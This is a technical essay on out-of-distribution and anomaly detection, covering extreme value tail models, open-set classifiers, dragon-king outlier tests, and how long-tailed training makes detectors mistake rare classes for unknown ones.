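The t distribution produces slightly fewer draws beyond two standard deviations than the Gaussian does. A small reference set may not show how the two differ further out, since 72% of samples of 100 draws from the t distribution contain nothing beyond five standard deviations. If normal inputs follow a Gaussian, a monitor that receives a million of them a day should record a deviation beyond five standard deviations about once every two days. If they follow the t distribution, it should record about 3,200 a day.

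The error also affects the estimated probability that an input is foreign. In the earlier example, one input per thousand was foreign, and foreign inputs had a standard deviation of 10. An input at +5 was 96% likely to be foreign, assuming the normal data were Gaussian. If the normal data instead follow the t distribution with the same standard deviation as that Gaussian, their density at +5 is about 630 times higher, and the probability that the input is foreign falls to 3.6%.

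Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, measured how often a wrong tail model raises false alarms. They simulated 10,000 samples of 1,000 values each from the Cauchy distribution and fitted each sample with a stretched exponential, which has thinner tails, using the top 10% of values except the top 1%. They then tested whether the fourth-largest value was where the curve predicted. At the 99% level, the test should reject about 1% of samples. It rejected 44.8%, even though every value came from the same distribution. When the data did follow a stretched exponential, it rejected 2.4%.

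### Modelling only the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record. Engineers use it to decide how high a flood or wave a structure must withstand. It models only the tail of a distribution, so the shape of the rest does not matter.

The method starts with a high threshold u and keeps only the values above it. The amount by which a value passes the threshold is its exceedance. As the threshold rises, the exceedances of most well-known distributions come to follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, which gives averages a common shape in a similar way. If X is a score above the threshold, the chance that its exceedance is greater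 than y is approximately

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off like a power of y. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/3.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The Gaussian belongs here.
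- If ξ is negative, the values have a ceiling at u − σ/ξ. For the rods with lengths spread evenly between 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, ξ is −1 and the ceiling is 10.1.

Statisticians usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the σ and ξ that make the exceedances of the k largest of n values most probable. A large k gives more data but lowers the threshold u, which brings in values for which the approximation is poor, while a small k leaves too few values to estimate the shape well. The chance that a new score exceeds x is k/n, the share of scores above the threshold, multiplied by the GPD formula with y = x − u.

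An older version of the theory divides the data into blocks, such as years, and models the largest value in each. These maxima follow a related family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. No such simple family covers every possible tail when each point has several measurements, but an anomaly score reduces each point to one number, so the single-variable theory applies.

### A worked extrapolation

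Suppose a detector has scored 10,000 normal inputs. A threshold of 5 leaves 100 exceedances, the highest score is 12.6, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. A new input then scores 15, higher than anything in the reference data. The estimated chance that a normal input scores at least this high is

(100 / 10,000) × (1 + 0.2 × 10)^(−5) = 0.01 × 3^(−5) ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 24,300.

A hundred exceedances don't determine the shape precisely. The estimate's large-sample standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.12 here, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both tails with a maximum possible score and tails heavier than that of the t distribution in the first table. The next table also includes the uncertainty in the scale and in the share of scores above the threshold, using the standard large-sample approximation.

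| Score | Estimated chance for a normal input | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 7,800 |
| 15 | 1 in 24,300 | 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 190,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 312,500 | 1 in 5,200 to 1 in 19 million |

The interval widens from a factor of about 2.4 either way at a score of 10 to about 60 at 25. These intervals are optimistic, because they are valid only if the scores are independent and the GPD is exactly right above 5. An analyst who assumed an exponential tail with the same average exceedance would estimate one in 300,000 for a score of 15 and about one in 900 million for 25.

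With n reference scores, this kind of extrapolation lets a detector set a false-positive rate below 1/n, which ranking alone cannot do. It still describes only normal data, so it cannot by itself give the odds that an input is out-of-distribution. Engelke and colleagues treat even points far from the training data as tail events. If the estimate for a score of 15 is right, a million normal inputs a day will produce about 41 scores that high.

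Several extremes together can provide more evidence than one, because a mixture of two sources may not fit the GPD. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) uses the quality of the fit to decide how many retrieved documents to pass to a language model. It assumes that the similarity scores of irrelevant documents have a GPD tail with a negative shape parameter, since similarity is bounded. If the cut-off is too strict, some relevant documents remain among the rejected ones and make the fit worse. A poor fit suggests a mixture but doesn't show which documents belong to which source. The fit can also be poor because the threshold is too low for the GPD approximation to hold.

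### Open-set classifiers

An open-set classifier has to recognise the classes it was trained on and reject inputs from any other class. Several use extreme value theory to set the distance from the training data beyond which they reject an input.

*The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) introduced one of the best-known extreme value classifiers. For each training example, the method halves the distances to examples of other classes and fits an extreme value curve to the smallest of these half-distances. The probability that a new input at distance d lies within that example's margin is then e^(−(d/σ)^α), with σ and α set by the fit. The classifier accepts the input if this probability is high enough for at least one training example.

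Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, found a flaw in this design. A class far from all the others gets very wide margins, so the classifier accepts almost anything near it, even though the distance between known classes doesn't indicate where an unknown class might be. With α = 3 and a new input at distance 3, the probability is 3% if the nearest class has close neighbours and σ is 2, but 97% if that class is isolated and σ is 10.

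Two alternative methods ignore the distances between known classes. One of them, the GPD classifier, uses the spacing of the distances from a new input to its nearest training examples. Inside a cloud of training data, the number of examples within a small radius grows as the radius to the power p, where p is the number of measurements. Outside the cloud, even the nearest example is some distance away, so all the nearest distances are similar.

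Suppose each input has two measurements and the five nearest examples are at distances 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2. The classifier divides each of the first four distances by the fifth and averages the logarithms of the ratios, which gives −0.40. This average estimates the shape parameter ξ of the negated distances. For an input ten units further from every example, the distances are 11, 11.4, 11.7, 12.0 and 12.2, and the average is −0.06. With enough data, the average for p measurements approaches −1/p if the input is inside the support of the normal data and 0 if it is outside.

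This first test comes unusually close to checking whether an input is outside the support rather than merely rare. If an input passes, the classifier estimates how large a ball around it must be to contain a fraction 1/n of the normal probability, and rejects the input if the ball is too large. This second test detects low density, so it also rejects tail events. To set both thresholds, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training example in turn as new and choose values that reject at most a fixed share of these examples, such as 5%.

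The GEV classifier is simpler and measures only rarity. It fits an extreme value distribution to the distance between each training example and its nearest neighbour, and rejects a new input if its nearest training example is improbably far away.

In a simulation with three known classes and one well-separated unknown class, the Extreme Value Machine had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.997 for the GPD classifier and 0.999 for the GEV classifier. The unknown class was deliberately placed close to an isolated known one to expose the Extreme Value Machine's flaw. On handwritten letters described by 16 features, with 15 letters known and up to 11 unknown, the GPD classifier did best, and all three extreme value methods beat a one-class support vector machine, a standard novelty detector.

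On thyroid patients, with healthy people as the known class, the GPD classifier scored 0.931, the support vector machine 0.912 and the GEV classifier 0.897. The first two scores are biased upward because they use the settings that performed best on the test. The comparison excludes the Extreme Value Machine because it needs at least two known classes.

These tests are from 2018 and used at most 21 measurements per input. Later work on images mostly treats extreme value theory as one component of a larger system. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) used the Extreme Value Machine in systems that learn the new classes they find. They also relayed a warning that, in the features of deep networks, unknown classes that overlap known ones may be at least as much of a problem as distant ones. An extreme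 value model of distance can't help with the overlapping classes. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) describes extreme value methods as early work on the problem that preceded neural approaches.

The idea is still in use. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes a way to detect unknown industrial faults by fitting a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between training samples and their class centres. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche et al., 2025) introduces SPADE, which fits a GPD for each class to the largest distances between training images and their neighbours in that class. SPADE rejects a new image only if its distance is extreme for every class.

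With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the normal data, SPADE had a slightly lower AUROC than the plain nearest-neighbour distance on four of five sets of foreign images. On close-up textures, for example, it scored 0.959 against 0.961. SPADE can change how the distances rank only through differences between its class models. Atienza and colleagues suggest that each model has too little data because it learns from a single class. SPADE held up better than the plain distance when they discarded most of the training set. On the hardest set of foreign images, a threshold that caught 95% of them also rejected 85% of the normal images.

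SPADE's output is the probability that an extreme normal image would lie closer to its own class than the image being scored does, although Atienza and colleagues call it the probability that the image is out-of-distribution.

### Black swans and dragon-kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) asks when an extreme event is too large even for a heavy tail. He starts from the observation that the sizes of many things, including earthquakes, cities and forest fires, roughly follow a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. If the tail continues smoothly to the largest events, they probably grew in the same way as the small ones, so a great earthquake would be a small one that did not stop. Sornette associates such events with the "black swans" popularised by Nassim Taleb, which are high-impact events that nobody can predict.

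Dragon-kings are events larger than the extrapolated tail predicts because another mechanism has amplified them. In a composite material under constant load, the energies of small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. Paris is also several times larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government.

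Wrongly assuming that events are independent can make a model underestimate how often extremes occur, just as a thin tail can. Stock market crashes are an example. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in one day about once in 1,000 trading days, or once every four years. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen once in a billion days, or about four million years, yet several crashes of that size have occurred within decades. Sornette explains this by arguing that losses lead to further losses during a crash. He therefore analyses whole runs of losses, called drawdowns, instead of single days.

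Classical statisticians usually wanted to keep outliers from distorting an average. Sornette wants to study them, because a separate mechanism behind them might give advance warning. Janczura and Weron consider this claim controversial, since identifying an unusual crash afterwards is much easier than spotting what will trigger the next one.

### A test for dragon-kings

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, devised a test that can be applied to a single suspect. If sizes follow a power law above some minimum, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, and the gaps between successive values have a simple pattern. The gap between the largest and second-largest is the widest on average, the next gap is half as wide, the one after that a third, and so on. The test proceeds as follows:

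- Take the logarithms and rank them from largest to smallest.
- Multiply the first gap by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. Under a power law, all the results now have the same average.
- Divide the average of the first r results, which belong to the suspects, by the average of the next m. Call this ratio T.

A large T means that the suspects stand too far above the rest. The chance of a T at least as large under a power law comes from a standard table, the F distribution, and does not depend on the exponent of the power law. With one suspect it is simply

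p = (1 + T/m)^(−m)

Suppose that a country's largest city has eight times the population of the second. The first gap is then ln 8, or 2.08. If the other scaled gaps average 0.67, which corresponds to a power law with exponent 1.5, T is 3.12. With four gaps for comparison, p is 10%. With 30 it is 5%, and it never falls below 4.4%, however many smaller cities we add. The largest city's size is therefore only moderate evidence against a power law by itself.

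Pisarenko and Sornette applied this test to cities in 13 countries and to urban agglomerations (cities with their suburbs) in six. They also used a second test, which fits a power law to the cities smaller than the suspected dragon-kings and calculates how often that law would produce a largest city, second-largest city and so on of the sizes observed. They counted any p-value below 10% as evidence of a dragon-king.

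| Data | Ranks used to fit the power law | Lowest p in the second test | Flagged by the gap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cities | 2–194 | 0.098 | London |
| Russian cities | 3–61 | 0.21 | Moscow and St Petersburg |
| French cities | 3–39 | 0.12 | None |
| French agglomerations | 2–37 | 0.145 | Paris |
| German cities | 2–55 | 0.43 | None |
| German cities | 5–15 | 0.0006 | The four largest |
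| US agglomerations | 2–39 | 0.27 | None |
| US agglomerations | 4–14 | 0.099 | New York, Los Angeles and Chicago |

The gap test gives its clearest result for Paris with its suburbs (p = 0.007). But it does not flag Paris within its city limits, and the second test does not flag either version. Germany has no dragon-kings when the comparison includes its 55 largest cities and four when it includes only the 15 largest. Pisarenko and Sornette conclude that it may be better to define a dragon-king relative to a stated number of smaller events.

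The p-values are also weaker evidence than they look. Thirteen tests at the 10% level would produce one or two false alarms on average even if every country followed a power law. The analysts chose the suspected outliers and cut-offs after looking at the plots, which makes low p-values more likely.

### How the tail model decides the verdict

Janczura and Weron argue that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature". Sornette had reported several among the Nasdaq's drawdowns after fitting a stretched exponential to all the drawdowns. When Janczura and Weron repeated that fit on 1,543 drawdowns from 1971 to 2000, nearly all of the largest 10% deviated from the curve. When they fitted the same kind of curve only to the top 10%, leaving out the top 1%, even the worst crashes fell within the expected range. They took this as a sign that the data needed a heavier-tailed distribution.

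Insured losses from US catastrophes gave a similar result. The three largest losses between 1990 and 2004 came from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of them looked like outliers against a Pareto distribution fitted to all the data, but none did against a power law fitted to the tail. The method still found outliers in electricity prices, during the day in New South Wales and only at night in Germany.

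Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, replied that fitting the curve only to the top 10% of drawdowns hides the effect, because if those drawdowns form their own group, none will stand out from the others. They took the two fits as proof that small and large drawdowns follow different distributions, and therefore that a different mechanism produces the large ones.

The first part of this reply is sound, but the data do not establish the second. A single distribution can also behave differently in the middle and the tail. Student's t distribution looks much like a Gaussian near the centre and a power law far out, so a thin-tailed curve fitted to all its draws would fail in the same way. The fits show that one stretched exponential does not describe the drawdowns. To show that a second mechanism produces the large events, we need evidence about how they arise, such as evidence of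 the feedback between traders that Sornette proposes. Sornette and Ouillon call the field delicate and difficult, partly because data on extremes are scarce.

### A second mechanism in the same population

Even a confirmed dragon-king can be in-distribution. Hawkins defined outliers as coming from a different mechanism, but a single source can contain several mechanisms, and its distribution is then a mixture of their outputs. If one input in 10,000 comes from a rare mechanism, inputs of that kind are in-distribution, but a training set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A GPD fitted to a training set without them would describe only the common mechanism, and the first event from the rare one could lie far beyond the extrapolated tail.

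Whether such an event is out of distribution depends on the reference data. The final rupture of a material is out of distribution for a detector trained on loading tests that stopped before the material broke, but rare and normal for one trained on tests that ran to the end. Sornette describes a similar contrast in rats given a drug that causes seizures. At low doses, the seizure energies followed a power law, and at high doses there was also an excess of large seizures. One of these extra large seizures would be out of distribution relative to the low-dose recordings but not the high-dose ones.

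The choice of reference data can determine whether an event looks like a dragon-king. Some seismologists, for example, found more large earthquakes along individual faults than a power law predicts. Others replied that the excess disappears when the faults of a region are analysed together.

Normal data can also include events with an unusual cause. In 1999, a storm brought 410 mm of rain in one day to a Venezuelan airport where the highest daily total since 1961 had been 140 mm. According to Sornette and Ouillon, a statistical study by Süveges and Davison assigned the storm to a type of long rainy spell, distinct from the local cloudbursts that produced the other large rainfalls. Both types of rainfall are part of the normal weather on that coast.

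## Rare classes mistaken for unknown classes

In labelled data, cases with an unusual cause often form a rare class. A collection of medical images might contain thousands of examples of common diseases and only ten of a rare one. The rare disease is in-distribution, but a classifier trained on the collection may produce similar outputs for it and for a disease missing from the collection. Many detectors compute their anomaly scores from the outputs of such classifiers, so they tend to mistake rare classes for unknown ones.

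### What classifier-based scores measure

A neural classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. It then computes a number for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

Some detectors use confidence scores, such as one minus the highest class probability, which are computed from the logits or probabilities and measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose. Others use feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measure how unusual the internal representation is. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows where an input came from, and that small improvements to the scores cannot fix this.

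Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard on a desk, although each has only one official label. A good classifier should be unsure which label to choose, so its uncertainty is not evidence that the image comes from a class outside the training set. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images that do come from such classes. Confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

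Classifiers can also be confident about inputs from classes they weren't trained on. A small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. It had learned features that distinguish trucks from cars, and some of those features also matched dogs.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 larger classifiers, with ImageNet as the normal data and three collections of foreign images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, plain confidence accepted 66.5% of foreign images on average, and three other scores computed from the logits or probabilities each accepted more than 60%. Larger models accepted fewer foreign images. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the four scores accepted 83% with the small network ResNet-18 and 45% with the largest version of DINOv2.

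They found a similar problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the model accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs from a different collection, written about image captions, which is no better than a detector that ignored its input. But this failure matters less in practice, because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels and the model may classify many of them correctly.

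### Features that cannot separate the two

A feature score can detect an out-of-distribution input only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The network didn't need any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

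To estimate the best that any feature score could do, the team trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no sample of the foreign images it will receive. With the features of the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear boundaries, since a curved boundary in the same features might separate the images better. The real detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, so they were not using all the information available to a linear boundary.

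Much of the waste came from irrelevant features. When the team used the foreign images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four models. For one model, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The best features therefore depend on which foreign inputs will arrive, as we would expect from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

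Pre-training can also expose a network to the supposedly unknown classes. Some of the best models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their AUROC was much higher than that of models with similar accuracy on normal images.

### Uncertainty from limited data

One proposed remedy is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as when a photograph shows two objects, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the right model. To estimate it, researchers train several networks, or keep a range of plausible parameter values, and measure how much the predictions disagree:

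entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose two models each give an image a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of cat and the other of dog, the average prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. Confidence, the highest class probability in the average prediction, is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Measuring disagreement between the models could therefore prevent false alarms on ambiguous photographs.

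A model's uncertainty about its estimates is less useful for separating rare inputs from foreign ones, because the model has little data about either. Suppose a model estimates, separately for each breed of animal, the chance that the correct label is "dog", and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 500 examples of a common breed, all labelled as dogs, the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.002. After two examples of a rare breed, also labelled as dogs, it is 0.19, and for a breed absent from the training data it is 0.29. By this measure, the rare breed is much closer to the absent breed than to the common one.

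Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that with unlimited normal data a classifier's parameters would become certain and its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, even though foreign inputs could still arrive. They demonstrated this by training a classifier on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, with a range of plausible weights for its last layer. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and detection of foreign inputs worsened until it was close to an ordinary classifier's.

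The objection depends on whether data on one class affects the model's uncertainty about others. In the breed example, the uncertainty about an absent breed stays at 0.29 however many other animals are in the data, because each breed has its own estimate. Neural classifiers use the same parameters for every input, so data on known classes can also make them certain about unknown ones. The experiment was an extreme case because it fixed the features and treated only the last layer as uncertain. A method that also kept its uncertainty about the features might stay more uncertain about unknown classes. It would still measure how well the data determine the label, and they can determine it poorly for a rare class as well as for an out-of-distribution input.

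### Long-tailed training data

Data are long-tailed when a few classes are common and many are rare. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests how this imbalance affects detectors. It uses CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the number of training images falls from 5,000 for aeroplanes to 50 for trucks. The test set has equal numbers of images from each of the ten classes.

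All six detection methods did worse after training on the long-tailed data. Averaged over six collections of foreign images, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.723 for plain confidence and from 0.967 to 0.899 for outlier exposure, which also trains on images from outside the normal classes. Some of the decline may reflect a smaller training set, since CIFAR10-LT has about 12,400 images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. But a plot of the features suggests that imbalance also had an effect, because foreign images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships but were well separated from common ones such as aeroplanes and birds.

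Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted the errors of three detection methods on CIFAR10-LT. The normal images that the detectors flagged as out-of-distribution tended to come from rare classes, and the out-of-distribution images that they accepted as normal tended to receive a common class's label.

A calculation with two classes shows how imbalance can cause both errors. Suppose the features of a truck photograph are 100 times as typical of trucks as of aeroplanes. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each should give "truck" a probability of 100/101, or 99%. If aeroplanes were 100 times as common in training, their frequency would cancel the evidence from the features, and the probability would be only 50%. For an out-of-distribution image whose features fit both classes equally well, the balanced classifier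 gives each class 50%, but the long-tailed one gives "aeroplane" 99%. Long-tailed training therefore gives the out-of-distribution image higher confidence than the truck, reversing the order under balanced training.

Having few training examples makes the first error worse. With only 50 examples of trucks, a network may not learn what trucks have in common, so a new truck may also provide weaker evidence for the truck class.

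### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure gives the network a second set of training images, called outliers, which belong to none of the normal classes. The network learns to classify the normal images and to be as uncertain as possible about the outliers. It minimises

loss = error on normal images + λ × distance from equal probabilities on outliers

where λ sets the relative weight of the two goals. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each.

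In *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning*, Shin and Chung (2024) measured the effect on common and rare classes separately. They trained networks on CIFAR10-LT and set each threshold to catch 95% of house-number images. The table also includes logit adjustment, a common way to improve accuracy on rare classes by compensating during training for how rarely each class appears.

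| Training method | Normal images flagged, all classes | Normal images flagged, three rarest classes | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, three rarest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.7% | 25.6% | 74.9% | 57.6% |
| Logit adjustment | 52.6% | 66.0% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Both | 17.9% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 57.9% |

After ordinary training, average confidence was 90% on the rarest classes and 87% on house numbers, so confidence hardly separated them. Outlier exposure lowered these figures to 47% and 11%, which is a large improvement, but the detector still flagged rare classes more often than others. It flagged 15.7% of images on average across the ten classes and 25.6% of those from the three rarest, which implies about 11.5% for the other seven.

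The last two rows show a conflict between the two goals. Adding outlier exposure to logit adjustment greatly reduced false alarms, but it lowered accuracy on the rarest classes from 64.2% to 57.9%. Shin and Chung traced the drop in accuracy to how the network updates the weights for each class. Each truck image in a training batch raises the probability of "truck" for similar images, while each outlier moves that probability towards 10%. Trucks make up 0.4% of the normal images, so a batch with 128 normal images and 128 outliers contains an average of about 0.5 truck images. Early in training, the outliers had more influence than the normal images on the weights for rare classes.

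Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognising known classes when their images differ from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on the balanced CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. It improved detection on most out-of-distribution datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the outliers used in training. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on blurred or altered images of the normal classes and on images of those classes from other datasets. Training a network to give low confidence to unfamiliar images may also lower its confidence on unusual images of a normal class, such as an odd photograph of a dog.

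### Pushing rare classes away from outliers

PASCL, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, acts on the features of rare classes. It adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes those of different images apart. For a rare-class image with features z and another image of the same class with features z⁺, the loss is

−log [ e^(z·z⁺/τ) / Σ e^(z·zₐ/τ) ]

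The product z·z⁺ grows as the two sets of features point in more similar directions. The sum includes other rare-class images and outliers, so the loss falls when z moves toward its own class and away from everything else in the sum. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest images.

PASCL leaves common classes out of this loss. Common classes and outliers make up most of the training images, so including the common classes would mostly teach the network to separate those two groups, which it already does well. PASCL also does not pull outliers towards each other, because they do not share a class.

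PASCL raised the average AUROC only slightly compared with outlier exposure, from 0.899 to 0.910 on CIFAR10-LT and from 0.726 to 0.733 on CIFAR100-LT. These averages understate its benefit for rare classes. In Shin and Chung's test with house numbers, PASCL flagged 18.4% of images from the three rarest classes, down from 25.6% with outlier exposure. The rate for the other seven classes hardly changed.

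Shin and Chung's method, RNA, avoids some of the conflict by using the length of the feature vector as the score. Doubling every feature doubles every logit, so the predicted class does not change. RNA trains the network to produce long feature vectors for normal images. The outliers do not enter the loss and pass through the network only to influence its batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a running average from each feature. As a result, most features of foreign images end up at zero, which makes their vectors short.

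In the house-number test, RNA wrongly flagged 15.3% of images from the rarest classes and classified 66.9% of them correctly, better than any other method in the table on both measures. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.756, compared with 0.682 for PASCL. But the new score probably matters more there than the new training, because Shin and Chung got an AUROC of 0.780 when they used the length of feature vectors as the score in a network trained with ordinary outlier exposure.

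### Giving outliers their own classes

Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability across the known labels when an input is unfamiliar, but the network also does this for normal images that are ambiguous or poorly learned. If the network instead has a separate class for outliers, it can split its probability for an unclear truck image between "truck" and "ship" without giving any to the outlier class.

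A single outlier class has to cover many unrelated things, so *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang) uses several, for example 30 alongside the 100 normal classes in CIFAR100-LT. The outliers are unlabeled, so at each training step the network assigns each one to the outlier class that currently fits it best. The anomaly score is the total probability of all the outlier classes. The method also cuts out parts of rare-class images and pastes them onto outliers or common-class images. This gives the network more varied examples of rare classes and discourages it from relying on the background. On CIFAR10-LT, EAT reached an average AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.910 for PASCL.

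How well an outlier class works depends on how well its examples represent the out-of-distribution inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the outlier class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to assign hamsters and mice to it, since they are more like porcupines.

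*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct for unrepresentative outliers while the detector is in use. The method keeps a running average of how strongly the inputs it classifies as foreign activate each class, then gives less weight to the classes that those inputs activate most, which are usually common ones. Rare normal inputs misclassified as foreign would distort this average, so Miao and colleagues also changed the training to make outputs for common and rare classes more equal.

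Uniform uncertainty may also discard useful information. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that a network should be allowed to treat a school bus as more like a truck than a cat, even if neither label is correct. They replace equal probabilities with a softened version of the network's own prediction. Compared with outlier exposure, this reduced FPR95 by 0.6 to 9.1 percentage points on three balanced benchmarks, which do not test whether it helps rare classes.

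### Correcting for class frequency

Liu and colleagues propose a correction based on how common each class is. If a detector trained on long-tailed data were to treat all K classes as equally common, its estimate that an input is normal should change by the factor

β(x) = (1/K) × Σ P(y | x) / P(y)

where P(y) is the share of class y in training and P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives it, assuming the input is normal. This is a simplified version that assumes each class looks the same in both situations. In CIFAR10-LT, aeroplanes make up 40% of the training images and trucks 0.4%. For an image that the classifier is sure is a truck, β is about 25, and for one that it is sure is an aeroplane, β is about 0.25. The correction therefore addresses both errors, by making the detector more willing to accept trucks and less willing to accept foreign images labelled as aeroplanes.

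By Bayes' rule, the factor should multiply the odds that an input is normal. A 50% probability of being normal would then rise to 96% for the truck and fall to 20% for the aeroplane. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the probability itself, which would give an impossible 1,250% for the truck. Their derivation assumes that changing the class proportions leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, which is not generally true. In practice, they have the network learn an additional factor for each class and image, and they penalise results above 100%.

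The experiments support the learned correction more than the simple formula. On CIFAR10-LT, the formula lowered the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.898, while the learned correction raised it to 0.922. Adding the learned correction to PASCL raised its AUROC on ImageNet-LT from 0.680 to 0.747.

Whether such a correction is appropriate depends on how common the classes are in use. The benchmarks train on long-tailed data but test on equal numbers from every class, so detectors score better if they ignore class frequency. Suppose 1% of the inputs to a deployed system are foreign and 0.4% are trucks. An image that is equally typical of trucks and of the foreign source is then 2.5 times as likely to be foreign as to be a truck. If trucks made up 10% of inputs, it would be ten times as likely to be a truck. An operator might still choose to protect rare classes because errors on them do more harm, but that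 choice doesn't improve the estimate of where the input came from.

### Refinements from 2025

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) combine an outlier class with contrastive losses for both rare and common classes. They change earlier methods of this kind in two ways. First, they give each class its own temperature, which depends on the class's size and falls during training, so the contrastive losses gradually pull and push examples more strongly. Second, they select outliers instead of drawing them at random. They first train on a mixture of outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither, then use only those that resemble neither for the last quarter of training.

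The RSCL method had an AUROC of 0.935 on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 0.917 for an earlier method, COCL. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues list 0.933 for COCL on the same benchmark. Differences between test runs can therefore be as large as the improvement from a new method. The FPR95 figures are even harder to compare because the two papers define the measure in opposite ways.

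*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network already trained on another large dataset. The method links each image to others with similar features, and a second network combines information from the linked images so that a rare-class image can benefit from its neighbours. The table compares classification accuracy on common and rare classes. The first three rows are from Feng and colleagues and the last is from Udayangani and colleagues.

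| Method | CIFAR10-LT, common / rare | CIFAR100-LT, common / rare | ImageNet-LT, common / rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 86% / 61% | 61% / 19% | 59% / 27% |
| PASCL | 86% / 65% | 61% / 19% | 61% / 30% |
| RSCL | 88% / 70% | 63% / 23% | 62% / 31% |
| Pre-trained network with links | 91% / 89% | 75% / 51% | 65% / 38% |

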